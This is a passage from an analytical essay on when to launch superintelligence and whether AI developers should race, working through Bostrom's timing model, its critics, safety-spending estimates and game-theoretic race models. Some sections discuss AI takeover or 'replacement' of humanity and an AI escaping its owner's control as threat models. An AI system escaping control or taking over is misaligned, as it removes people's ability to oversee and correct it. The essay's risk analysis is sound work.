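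Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that if the AI is safe, medicine stops aging and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years. If the AI isn't safe, everyone dies at once. Launching now is better than never launching as long as the risk is below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, which is more than the 40 they would have without the AI.

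That limit is so high because the reward is so large. If success raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. With the full 1,400 years but a 3 percent discount rate, Bostrom's formulas put it at 44 percent. (It is above the 30 percent in the earlier example mainly because Bostrom gives people a constant yearly chance of dying, not exactly 40 years.)

Most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about when to launch rather than whether to. Waiting gives researchers time to make the AI safer, but some people die while they wait. Suppose the risk from launching today is 20 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, a person also has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year. Since the launch had only an 80 percent chance of helping, this lowers the person's chance of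 benefiting by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel, so the best delay is short. The table gives the paper's best delays at this rate of safety progress.

| Risk if launched today | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3%, and life afterwards twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

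Delays are shorter if safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and usually also if it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

Discounting lengthens the delay when AI only makes life longer, but it can shorten the delay when AI also makes life much better. Under Bostrom's formula, with the same safety progress and no change in the quality of life, immediate launch is best up to a risk of 19 percent without discounting and 15 percent with a 3 percent discount rate. If life afterwards would be ten times as good, the same discounting raises the limit from 19 to 32 percent, because the better life would begin right after a successful launch and an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it.

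Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In another version of the model, each extra year of life is therefore worth a little less than the one before. This raises the best delay at a 20 percent risk from zero to 1.1 years in the last column of the table.

The timing of a pause matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about another year, and then slow down. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years once AGI is possible. In some, it is also best to hurry to reach that stage. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests could show how dangerous the system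 was, the developer should choose when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance.

Bostrom warns that a badly managed pause could do harm, for example by moving research to less careful countries or turning into a permanent ban. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was less guarded in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), where he headed a summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

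### Objections to counting only years of life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about besides their own wellbeing. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

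Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Kulveit thinks that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the surgery analogy gives the patient no say in the operation. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's moral viewpoint as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately.

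Even a modest concern for anything beyond one's own lifespan can change the results a great deal. Another commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk and no discounting, that sacrifice would allow a delay of almost 11 years instead of 8 months, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of about 19 percent.

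These objections weaken Bostrom's paper more as advice to humanity than as a description of a selfish developer. A founder who wants above all to live for centuries, and cares little about what happens afterwards, fits its assumptions quite well. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. A person is much more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to go extinct from causes other than AI, so the person has more reason to hurry.

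### How much a delay costs

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is not a good reason to race. A developer that holds back can usually try again later, or somebody else will. The downside of holding back is therefore the chance of dying during the delay, not the loss of the whole 1,400 years.

Suppose a founder has a 1 percent chance of dying each year. The chance of dying within five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. If the founder wants only to live as long as possible, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points. If the risk today is 20 percent, a smaller cut of about 4 points is enough, because a founder who dies during the delay might have been killed by an immediate launch anyway.

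Bostrom's timing model allows for a later attempt, but it overstates how much most people lose by waiting. The model converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But a person with 40 years left is unlikely to die soon, and most of the danger comes decades later. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population.

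With a death rate of 1 percent instead of 2.5 percent, and no discounting, the best delay under Bostrom's formula rises from 8 months to more than 8 years at a 20 percent risk, and from 9 years to about 17 at a 50 percent risk. The 17-year delay is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will be older by then and more likely to die. But the short delays in the paper depend heavily on the higher death rate.

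The risk of dying during a delay also varies with age. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people in their early twenties at about 0.07 percent, so they have about a third of a percent chance of dying during a five-year delay. For a founder with a 5 percent chance of dying each year, the risk over the same period is about 23 percent. Two founders of different ages who both want to live for centuries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a five-year pause without either misjudging the danger.

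People lose even less by waiting if they can live longer without superintelligence. Several commenters on LessWrong complained that Bostrom gives too little weight to ordinary medical research and leaves out cronyics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make a longer delay worthwhile, although longevity research has been slow so far and very few people sign up for cryonics. Bostrom's paper suggests that if age-related decline could be slowed by 90 percent five years from now, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, when it would be much safer.

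### When a rival would build it anyway

A cure for aging would probably be one of the shared benefits. If so, racing can help a founder live longer only by making the cure arrive sooner, at most by as much time as the founder's company takes off the wait for AGI.

If a rival would finish three months later, a founder with a 1 percent yearly risk of dying who races is 0.25 percentage points more likely to live to see the cure. If that is the only benefit, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 0.25 points to the risk of catastrophe. For a founder with a 5 percent yearly risk of dying, the limit is about 1.25 points. A ten-year pause by every developer would lower the first founder's chance of living to see the cure by nearly 10 points and the second's by about 40. Wanting to live much longer is therefore a strong reason to oppose a long joint pause, especially for an old founder,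 but a weak reason to race a rival that is close behind.

Bostrom's model can't show whether a developer should race, because in the main calculations a single decision-maker chooses the launch date. Bostrom does discuss rivals when comparing kinds of pause, and finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause is unlikely to become permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. If a leader uses a three-month lead for testing, it delays the cure by at most three months. For a founder with a 1 percent annual death rate, that raises the chance of dying before the cure arrives by at most a quarter of a percentage point. If the testing lowers extinction risk by more than that, only the prize for finishing first could make skipping it rational.

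Some commenters doubted that everyone would get life extension. If the winner kept the treatment for its friends, or a winning state denied it to its enemies, life extension would become part of the prize and a much stronger reason to race. A high price alone wouldn't have this effect on most founders of large AI companies, because they could afford the treatment.

### Whether the fear of extinction makes people impatient

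Tan argues that greater danger does not slow the race, for two reasons. One is that the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between leading and following. The other, which Tan says *The Paradox of Doom* demonstrates, is that people who see a larger threat of extinction become more impatient, and so have less incentive to reduce that threat.

Growiec and Prettner do argue this, but with an important exception that Tan leaves out. In their model, a purely selfish person discounts the future only because they might not live to see it. The discount rate is therefore roughly the person's yearly chance of dying individually plus the yearly chance of human extinction. If the individual risk is 1 percent and the extinction risk rises from 0.1 to 2 percent, the weight on a benefit 20 years away falls from about 80 percent to about 55 percent. Investments that pay off slowly become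 less attractive, and Growiec and Prettner infer that this includes investments in preventing extinction.

The exception is a measure that people expect to lower the risk of extinction, because they then also expect to live longer, and the extra impatience shrinks. Most safety spending is meant to lower that risk, so the exception applies to much of what the claim covers.

The paradox that greater danger makes safety less valuable holds for measures that reduce the risk by a small fixed amount, but not for those that remove a fixed share of it. For a person with a 1 percent yearly risk of dying from other causes, halving a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction adds about 4 years to life expectancy, while halving a 2 percent risk adds about 17. Removing 0.05 percentage points also adds about 4 years when the extinction risk is 0.1 percent, but only about 0.6 years when it is 2 percent, because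 the person probably won't live long either way.

The model also does not include a decision about how much to spend on safety, or data on whether people who fear extinction become more impatient. Growiec and Prettner did calculate a willingness to pay in their earlier paper. With log utility, a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.

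Even if fear did make developers impatient, it wouldn't always make them race. Impatience would make early profits more tempting, but it would also make developers care less about the chance to live for centuries.

*The Paradox of Doom* also shows how caring about descendants can change the effect of age. If a founder cares about descendants as much as about themselves, and the family stays the same size, the discount rate no longer includes the founder's own risk of dying, because the descendants will still be there to benefit. It still includes the risk of extinction, which would kill the descendants too. An old founder who cares this much about descendants has much less reason to hurry than one who cares only about their own life.

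A developer applying the test for racing should not count extinction twice. If the probabilities already include the chance of dying in a catastrophe, adding it to the discount rate too undervalues the future. Bostrom avoids this by using the discount rate only for pure impatience and treating the risk of death separately.

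## Comparing the developer's answer with society's

A founder can correctly estimate the danger, the benefits of winning and the losses from waiting, and still accept a risk that other people would refuse. One way to measure this disagreement is to ask each side how much a year's delay would have to lower the probability of catastrophe to be worthwhile. The larger the reduction someone requires, the more willing they are to proceed without the delay.

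### Counting only people now alive

Suppose safe AI would stop people dying of age and disease. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the 8 billion now alive. For the living as a group, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. As in Jones's growth model, the size of the population cancels out, because the losses and gains from delay are both proportional to it.

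A founder with a 0.2 percent chance of dying each year would need a cut of only 0.2 points. If nothing else were at stake, the founder should be more patient than the world as a whole. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and often less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore want to move faster.

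A prize for winning the race can reverse the comparison, making the founder less patient than the world as a whole. Suppose the founder is in the lead, and a year's delay would hold up AGI for everyone but also let rivals catch up, lowering the founder's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. If winning is worth a tenth of what the founder would lose in a catastrophe, the delay must cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 more percentage point to be worthwhile for the founder, or 1.2 points in total. The prize makes the founder's share of the gain from speed larger than their share of the loss from a catastrophe.

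Even people with equal shares can disagree if they feel differently about risk. In Jones's working paper, a person with nearly log utility would accept a 35 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth, while a person with γ at 3 would accept only 1.9 percent. If founders were like the first person and the public like the second, founders would accept a 10 percent risk that the public would reject. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) suggests in passing that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. This is only a guess, but it is plausible because cautious people seldom start companies that will probably fail.

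The disagreement is much smaller if AI also halves the death rate. The two limits are then 57 and 26.5 percent, so one is about twice as high as the other instead of 18 times as high. Different attitudes to risk therefore lead founders and the public to disagree mainly when the expected benefit is wealth.

### Adding people who are not yet born

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated how many future lives human extinction could prevent. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for every person alive today. Bostrom considered this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. But using this estimate here means valuing a future life as highly as a present one, and assuming that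 humanity will last another billion years if AI doesn't cause its extinction.

With a year's delay, 62 million people now alive would still lose their chance of a longer life. Suppose future people also lost one of their billion years, which is equivalent to another 10 million lives. The total of 72 million is tiny compared with the 10¹⁶ future lives at stake. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by just 0.0000007 percentage points, about a millionth of the reduction needed if only people now alive counted.

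That result depends on humanity being safe while it waits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers a world where other dangers, such as engineered diseases, carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year until a safe superintelligence removes them. Each year of waiting then carries a 0.1 percent chance of losing the whole future, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points.

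There would also be fewer future lives if those dangers never go away. With a 0.1 percent chance of extinction every year, humanity could expect to last about another 1,000 years. If a billion people were alive at a time, that would mean 10 billion future lives, not many more than the number of people alive now. A year's delay would then need to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points.

| Whose interests count | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay, in percentage points |
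|---|---|
| A founder with no prize to win | 0.2 |
| The same founder with a prize | 1.2 |
| Everyone alive today | 0.8 |
| Everyone alive and 10¹⁶ future people | 0.0000007 |
| The same, if safe AI would end a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 0.1 |
| Everyone alive and future people, if that yearly risk never ends | 0.4 |

Counting future people lowers society's figure by a factor of between two and a million, but the founder's figure stays at 1.2 unless the founder also cares about future people.

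The same model can show how long each party should wait. If safety work removes a fraction *r* of the remaining AI risk each year, and λ is the yearly risk of dying from something else, the best time to deploy is when the AI risk has fallen to

λ / (λ + *r*)

Suppose *r* is 10 percent. For humanity, with λ at 0.1 percent, the limit is about 1 percent. For a person who cares only about their own survival and has a 1 percent yearly chance of dying, the limit is about 9 percent. If the risk today is 20 percent, that person should wait 8 years and humanity should wait 30.

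Because of this gap, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that sharing a safety technique could do harm. If the technique cut a system's risk from 12 to 5 percent, a selfish developer might deploy at once, even though waiting would be better for humanity. But sharing the technique is harmful only if the developer would otherwise have waited until the risk was below 5 percent. If it would have deployed at 9 percent anyway, the technique makes everyone safer.

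### The case for spending on safety without the far future

Governments could have strong reasons to pay for safety even if future people counted for nothing. Jones finds the best level of spending by weighing what people give up by spending another dollar on safety against the extra life they can expect in return. At that level, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, the risk itself, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180 give a ratio of 1.8 percent.

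Jones's main estimate of 15.8 percent of national output rests on more specific assumptions, including that spending a whole year's output on safety would achieve half of the possible reduction in risk. Since nobody knows the true figures, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from zero to 2 percent and the effectiveness of spending over a wide range. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The main estimate rises to 29.5 percent if Jones also counts one future generation as large as today's population.

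One person's spending barely reduces the risk, so by this calculation a selfish developer has reason to support a tax but not to donate. Jones calls the externalities from the labs' actions "huge" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. A lab head can lower the risk more easily than a taxpayer, for instance by testing a system for longer, so a selfish lab head may still have reason to take some precautions alone.

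Carl Shulman, who made the argument about small additions to risk, reaches a similar conclusion with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for transport and pollution rules, and propose a ten-year program against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The program would cost less than $400 billion, of which AI might account for up to $10 billion.

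They assume the program would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the program's cost.

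The result depends heavily on the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. If the program achieved half as much, the benefit would be $323 billion, which is less than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is more realistic. At 0.5 points, with each life valued at $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost.

If Americans split the cost of the program equally, each would pay about $1,200 for a benefit worth about $2,000. A founder who paid the whole $400 billion would still get a benefit worth only about $2,000. Shulman and Thornley conclude that few people have a self-interested reason to work for a safer world, even though many would benefit from one.

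A state has more reason to pay to lower the risk than a founder does, because it considers the harm to all its citizens, though it may ignore the harm to people in other countries. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk by the same 0.1 points. By their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

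They also argue that governments shouldn't base policy on the enormous value of future lives, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They expect such a policy to add little safety, since the best measures already pass the ordinary test and further measures would partly overlap with them. For example, if safer laboratory research and early detection would each halve the risk from engineered diseases, the first to be adopted would remove half of the original risk and the second only a quarter.

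So two governments could disagree by a factor of a million about the value of the future and still fund many of the same programs. They might disagree much more about how fast AI should advance than about those programs. Shulman and Thornley say that a government devoted to future generations would burden the living, in part by regulating technology very cautiously.

### Barnett's case against counting the far future

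Barnett's earlier claim that a lab already counts "a big slice" of society's costs is much harder to accept if society includes 10¹⁶ future people. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that they should carry little weight here. (Longtermists are people who give great importance to effects on the far future.)

Part of the argument is that nobody can predict such distant effects. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years, and almost nobody would accept a ruinous war based on a calculation that it would bring benefits over the next billion years.

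Barnett's main objection is that a large enough asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, whereas an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, build its own civilization and perhaps spread through space. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but the future would not be empty.

Barnett therefore weighs the danger to living people against the benefits to them. A one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points would be worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that lowered it by 1 point would not, because nearly a billion people would die during those ten years. Both judgments fit the figure of 0.8 points a year for everyone alive today.

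Barnett also thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly help, since planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer through widespread use. Someone who cares a great deal about future people could accept both claims, because they are about the size of the risk and a developer's effect on it.

A commenter, Denkenberger, replied that Barnett's argument works only if a future run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans, because even a small difference would add up to an enormous one over so many lives. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover might only postpone it, giving humans extra time in control that would be very brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger responded that the stakes remain astronomical unless humans are virtually certain to lose control eventually.

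Denkenberger's arithmetic is right if we use Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives. Suppose preventing a takeover had only a 1 percent chance of keeping humans in control for good, and a future run by AI were worthless. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of takeover by just 0.00007 percentage points. That 1 percent chance would have to fall to about one in a million before the future mattered no more than the people now alive. But some people refuse to let tiny chances of vast benefits settle a decision, and the calculation assumes that we know which future would be better.

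The commenters disagreed about that too. Charlie Guthmann doubted that anyone can tell whether a human future in space would be good on balance. Dylan Richardson thought that AI minds might be very different from ours, perhaps with only brief bursts of experience, and might never build a civilization. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people could use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before machines could keep the power plants running. Then nothing would replace humanity, so Barnett's main objection wouldn't apply.

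Guthmann also objected that Barnett distrusts predictions of harm but takes the medical benefits for granted, even though new drugs need years of testing and approval. The benefits are uncertain, but slow approval alone doesn't reduce the harm from delaying AGI. If cures always came ten years after AGI, postponing AGI by a year would still postpone the cures by a year.

A selfish developer should make the same choice whoever is right, because it gives no weight to future people. But the harm that choice does to everyone else depends on who is right.

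### Developers who would accept AI successors

Barnett regards replacement as a disaster for the people alive today, but some prominent figures in AI have sounded less troubled. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes an account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page reportedly said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, and called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans. The supplement also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked people to imagine that AIs had killed everyone, then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life".

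A developer who sees value in a future of AI successors has a smaller private loss from human extinction. Suppose a developer values their own survival at 10 and the long future of intelligent life at 90. If they think only a human future has value, they lose 100 in a catastrophe. If they think AI successors would do just as well, they lose 10, and should accept ten times as much added risk for the same gain. If they valued the successors' future at more than 100, they would count the catastrophe as a gain.

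Evidence about the AI successors might change this developer's mind even if better evidence about the probability of extinction would not, because an AI that killed everyone could then do nothing that Page or Sutton would admire. The quotes from Page and Sutton don't show how much either man values his own life or whether he would take more risk to get AI sooner, and Page's words are secondhand.

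### Why altruists may still race

Caring about everyone equally removes the externality, but two developers who do so may still race if each thinks the world would be worse off with the other in charge.

Suppose two founders, A and B, each value a safe future led by their own company at 100, a safe future led by the other's company at 80, and extinction at zero. They have equal chances of winning if both race or both hold back, but if only one races, that founder has a 75% chance of winning. Each founder who races adds 3 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The table gives their expected values, rounded, with A's first.

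| Two altruists | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 90, 90 | 82, 92 |
| **A races** | 92, 82 | 85, 85 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, although neither founder is selfish or mistaken about the danger.

If the future held a million times as many people and the founders cared about all of them, every number in the table would be a million times larger, and the founders would make the same choices. More trust between them would favor holding back. If each valued the other's future at 99 instead of 80, both should hold back whatever the other did.

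An altruist's reason to race therefore depends on how much the future varies with who wins. Bostrom has suggested that people who care equally about all periods of time should concentrate on reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin). *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this would be right if likely futures fell into two sharply different groups, one of them extremely good, but that many actions can greatly affect the long-term future without changing that risk. If futures did divide that way, an altruist would mostly want somebody to succeed safely and would have little reason to beat a careful rival, but if they vary more widely, the altruist may care a great deal about who wins.

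An altruist who trusts a rival's values may still doubt that the rival will develop AI safely. This is the saviour's reason for racing, and it gets stronger the more people the altruist cares about.

Both founders in the example would prefer a joint slowdown, so they should be trying hard to arrange one. *Making Sense of the Death Race* applies a similar test to AI researchers who say they must build superintelligence because otherwise China will. It argues that if they really expected both outcomes to be horrible, they would at least raise the idea of an international treaty.

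## Combining the estimates into a verdict

Suppose five founders each control an AI company and care only about themselves. Each values survival at 100 and winning at 10. Each can either race or hold back, which means going slower and taking more precautions. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if all five race and 5 percent if all five hold back. If all five make the same choice, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. A founder who races while the others hold back wins unless there is a catastrophe, and one who holds back while the others race never wins.

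Each founder has to make two comparisons, because the others may race or restrain. If the other four race, joining them gives a 90 percent chance of survival and a one-in-five chance at the prize. Restraining gives up the prize but lowers the risk by the founder's own contribution, *c*:

Race: 0.90 × (100 + 2) = 91.8

Restrain: (0.90 + *c*) × 100

So racing pays if *c* is below 1.8 percentage points. If the other four restrain, the sums are:

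Race: (0.95 − *c*) × 110

Restrain: 0.95 × (100 + 2) = 96.9

Racing is now worthwhile if *c* is below about 6.9 points. The limit is higher because racing alone raises a founder's chance of winning from 20 to 100 percent, while joining a race raises it only from zero to 20 percent.

### Four games from two numbers

A founder's own contribution may be large in one case and small in the other. The two limits therefore allow four combinations.

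| | Adds under 6.9 points if others restrain | Adds over 6.9 points if others restrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds under 1.8 points if others race** | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| **Adds over 1.8 points if others race** | Chicken | Restraint is best whatever others do |

A prisoner's dilemma arises when each company is a small, separate source of danger. If each of the five racers adds 1 percentage point, the risk rises from 5 to 10 percent. Each founder should race whatever the others do, but when they all race, each ends up with 91.8 instead of 96.9.

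The race becomes a game of Chicken when the danger comes from crowding. A company far ahead of the rest has time to test its systems, but each new racer shortens the leads. Suppose the first racer adds nothing to the risk, and the next four add 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 points. The fifth company should then hold back, but the fourth should race, because with only four racers sharing the chance of winning, racing is worthwhile if it adds less than 2.3 points. The race settles at four racers and an 8 percent risk. Each racer has an expected payoff of 94.3, compared with 92 for the company that holds back, so every company would prefer that another one hold back.

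The other two games can arise only if a lone racer adds more than 6.9 points of risk. All five racers together add only 5, so either one racer would have to be more dangerous than five, or the technology would have to be more dangerous than estimated here.

The developers face a stag hunt if the risk is 5 percent when everyone restrains but 20 percent once anyone races, however many join in. A lone racer adds 15 points of risk, which is far too much to justify racing, but a founder who joins an existing race adds none and so should join. Restraint is stable here, but it takes a lot of trust. If the other four decide independently, a founder should restrain only if each of them is at least 72 percent likely to do so.

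If each racing developer adds a large, separate risk of extinction, restraint is the best choice for each one, whatever the others do. If each adds 8 percentage points, five racers bring the risk to 45 percent. The fifth developer would then gain from joining the other four only if doing so added less than 1.1 points, rather than 8.

The value of winning matters as much as the kind of danger. In the table, each racer again adds 1 point, and only the value of winning varies.

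| Value of winning | Limit if others race | Limit if others restrain | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 points | 6.9 points | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 3.6 points | Chicken |
| 1 | 0.18 points | 0.75 points | Restraint is best |

So these founders could agree about every danger and still play three different games, depending on how much they wanted to win.

### Racing against a rival that holds back

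*W* / (*W* + *D*), the threshold at which a prisoner's dilemma turns into a stag hunt, comes from the comparison with a restrained rival. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, both get zero. A side that builds alone gains *W* if it keeps control of its AI and suffers a catastrophe with probability *p*. Writing |*D*| for the size of the loss, building alone is worth

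(1 − *p*)*W* − *p*|*D*|

This is zero when *p* equals *W* / (*W* + |*D*|), and negative when *p* is higher. For example, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 offsets a 10 percent chance of losing 9.

For the five founders, the same formula gives 10/110, or 9.1 percent. Their actual limit was 6.9 points, mainly because a founder who restrains alongside the others still has a one-in-five chance of winning, whereas the formula assumes that restraint means nobody builds anything.

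The formula leaves out the harm from losing because a rival that isn't building can't win, but that harm strongly affects how much trust the two sides need. Suppose winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −9, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. If losing is worth −1, a side should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to do so. If losing is worth −5, the threshold rises to 71 percent. Fear of losing can therefore make an agreement fail even when neither side wants to race alone.

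If the rival does build, the risk of catastrophe is *p* whether or not the developer also builds, because the post assumes that the winner's AI alone determines whether there is a catastrophe. Building is then always better than holding back, unless catastrophe is certain.

In the discussion under the post, its author points out that restraint could become the best choice whatever the other side does, if the loser's AI were dangerous too. Suppose each side that builds creates its own independent risk of catastrophe, *p*, and the payoffs are 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 10 percent, but it is a stag hunt only between 10 and about 11 percent. Above that, each side should hold back even if the other builds. The verdict can therefore depend on whether a second dangerous system adds to the risk.

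The paper also describes a case in which racing isn't a trap. If winning is good enough compared with losing and the risk is low, both sides prefer a race to a world where nobody builds, so neither would want a treaty. This situation is known as deadlock. If we again assume that only the winner's AI matters, and winning is worth 2 with the other payoffs unchanged, deadlock occurs below a risk of about 5 percent.

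### Three models of rival states

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is very dangerous if the assumptions of people who want the United States to race are true. Those assumptions are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centers. An AI that could defeat a superpower's military would be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overthrow their own government.

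They conclude that the game is a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with a payoff table. As printed, the table fits their description only if the second number in each cell belongs to the state choosing the row. In the usual order, with A's payoff first, it becomes:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, A should restrain if B is more than 11 percent likely to do so.

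Their argument for this structure has a gap. They infer from the dangers that both states would prefer nobody to build superintelligence, and from this that neither would build it if the other didn't. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint, and they race anyway. The conclusion depends mostly on what states are assumed to want. A state that cares only about security gains little by beating a rival that isn't competing, so its *W* is close to zero, and so is the risk at which it should hold back. A state that wanted supremacy for its own sake would have a higher threshold.

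The danger of war makes a stag hunt more likely. Katzke and Futerman observe that a rival is less likely to attack if it thinks it might win the race. A state that races alone and pulls far ahead may therefore be more likely to be attacked than one that joins a close race.

They also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Building therefore halves the chance of an outcome that bad. This result depends on treating Chinese dominance and extinction as equally bad. If a Chinese system would carry the same 10 percent risk, and the United States cares only about avoiding these outcomes, it should hold back as long as Chinese dominance is less than about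 44 percent as bad as extinction.

Abraham and colleagues make fewer assumptions about what states want. In their model, AGI is certain to arrive, and two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that finishes first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost, written here as *K*, for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Restraint is stable if

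*K* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Suppose finishing first is worth 10 more than finishing second, and a country that doesn't accelerate has a 10 percent chance of finishing first against one that does. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 90 percent, which is worth 4. The game is a stag hunt if *K* is more than 4 and a prisoner's dilemma otherwise.

Abraham and colleagues dismiss the game of chicken as unrealistic because their model would produce it only under conditions such as a country being more likely to win if it went slower. The model has this requirement because they assume that one accelerating country does as much harm as two. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In the example, if one accelerating country did 1 unit of harm to each side and two did 7, each would want to accelerate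 only if the other didn't.

They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it arrives, the countries earn money from the AI they already have. Suppose the chance is 10 percent per round, and a country that accelerates alone earns 1 more each round than it would under joint restraint. On average, it earns an extra 9 before AGI arrives. If the countries choose their pace once and for all, the danger needed to make restraint stable rises from 4 to 13. So the money earned before AGI arrives can be a stronger reason to race than the prize at the end, especially when AGI is far off.

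Retaliation makes restraint easier to sustain. If each country accelerates permanently once it sees the other do so, a cheater gets only one round of extra income and better odds. If both countries also earn the same when they accelerate together as when they both restrain, the danger needed for stable restraint falls from 13 to 1.3. Retaliation works only if each country can see what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues put heavy weight on verification.

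In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause removes the 15 percent risk of catastrophe from a state's own system but lowers its chance of finishing first. How much lower depends on how far ahead one state is and how uncertain the path to superintelligence is. The last important number is *C*, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win.

In their winner-takes-all case, a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat zero and a catastrophe −*C*. The five founders, who valued survival at ten times the prize, would have a *C* of 10. When two states are level and the path is fairly certain, the paper's formulas give these results:

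- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each should do what the other does.
- Above about 8.9, both should pause whatever the other does.

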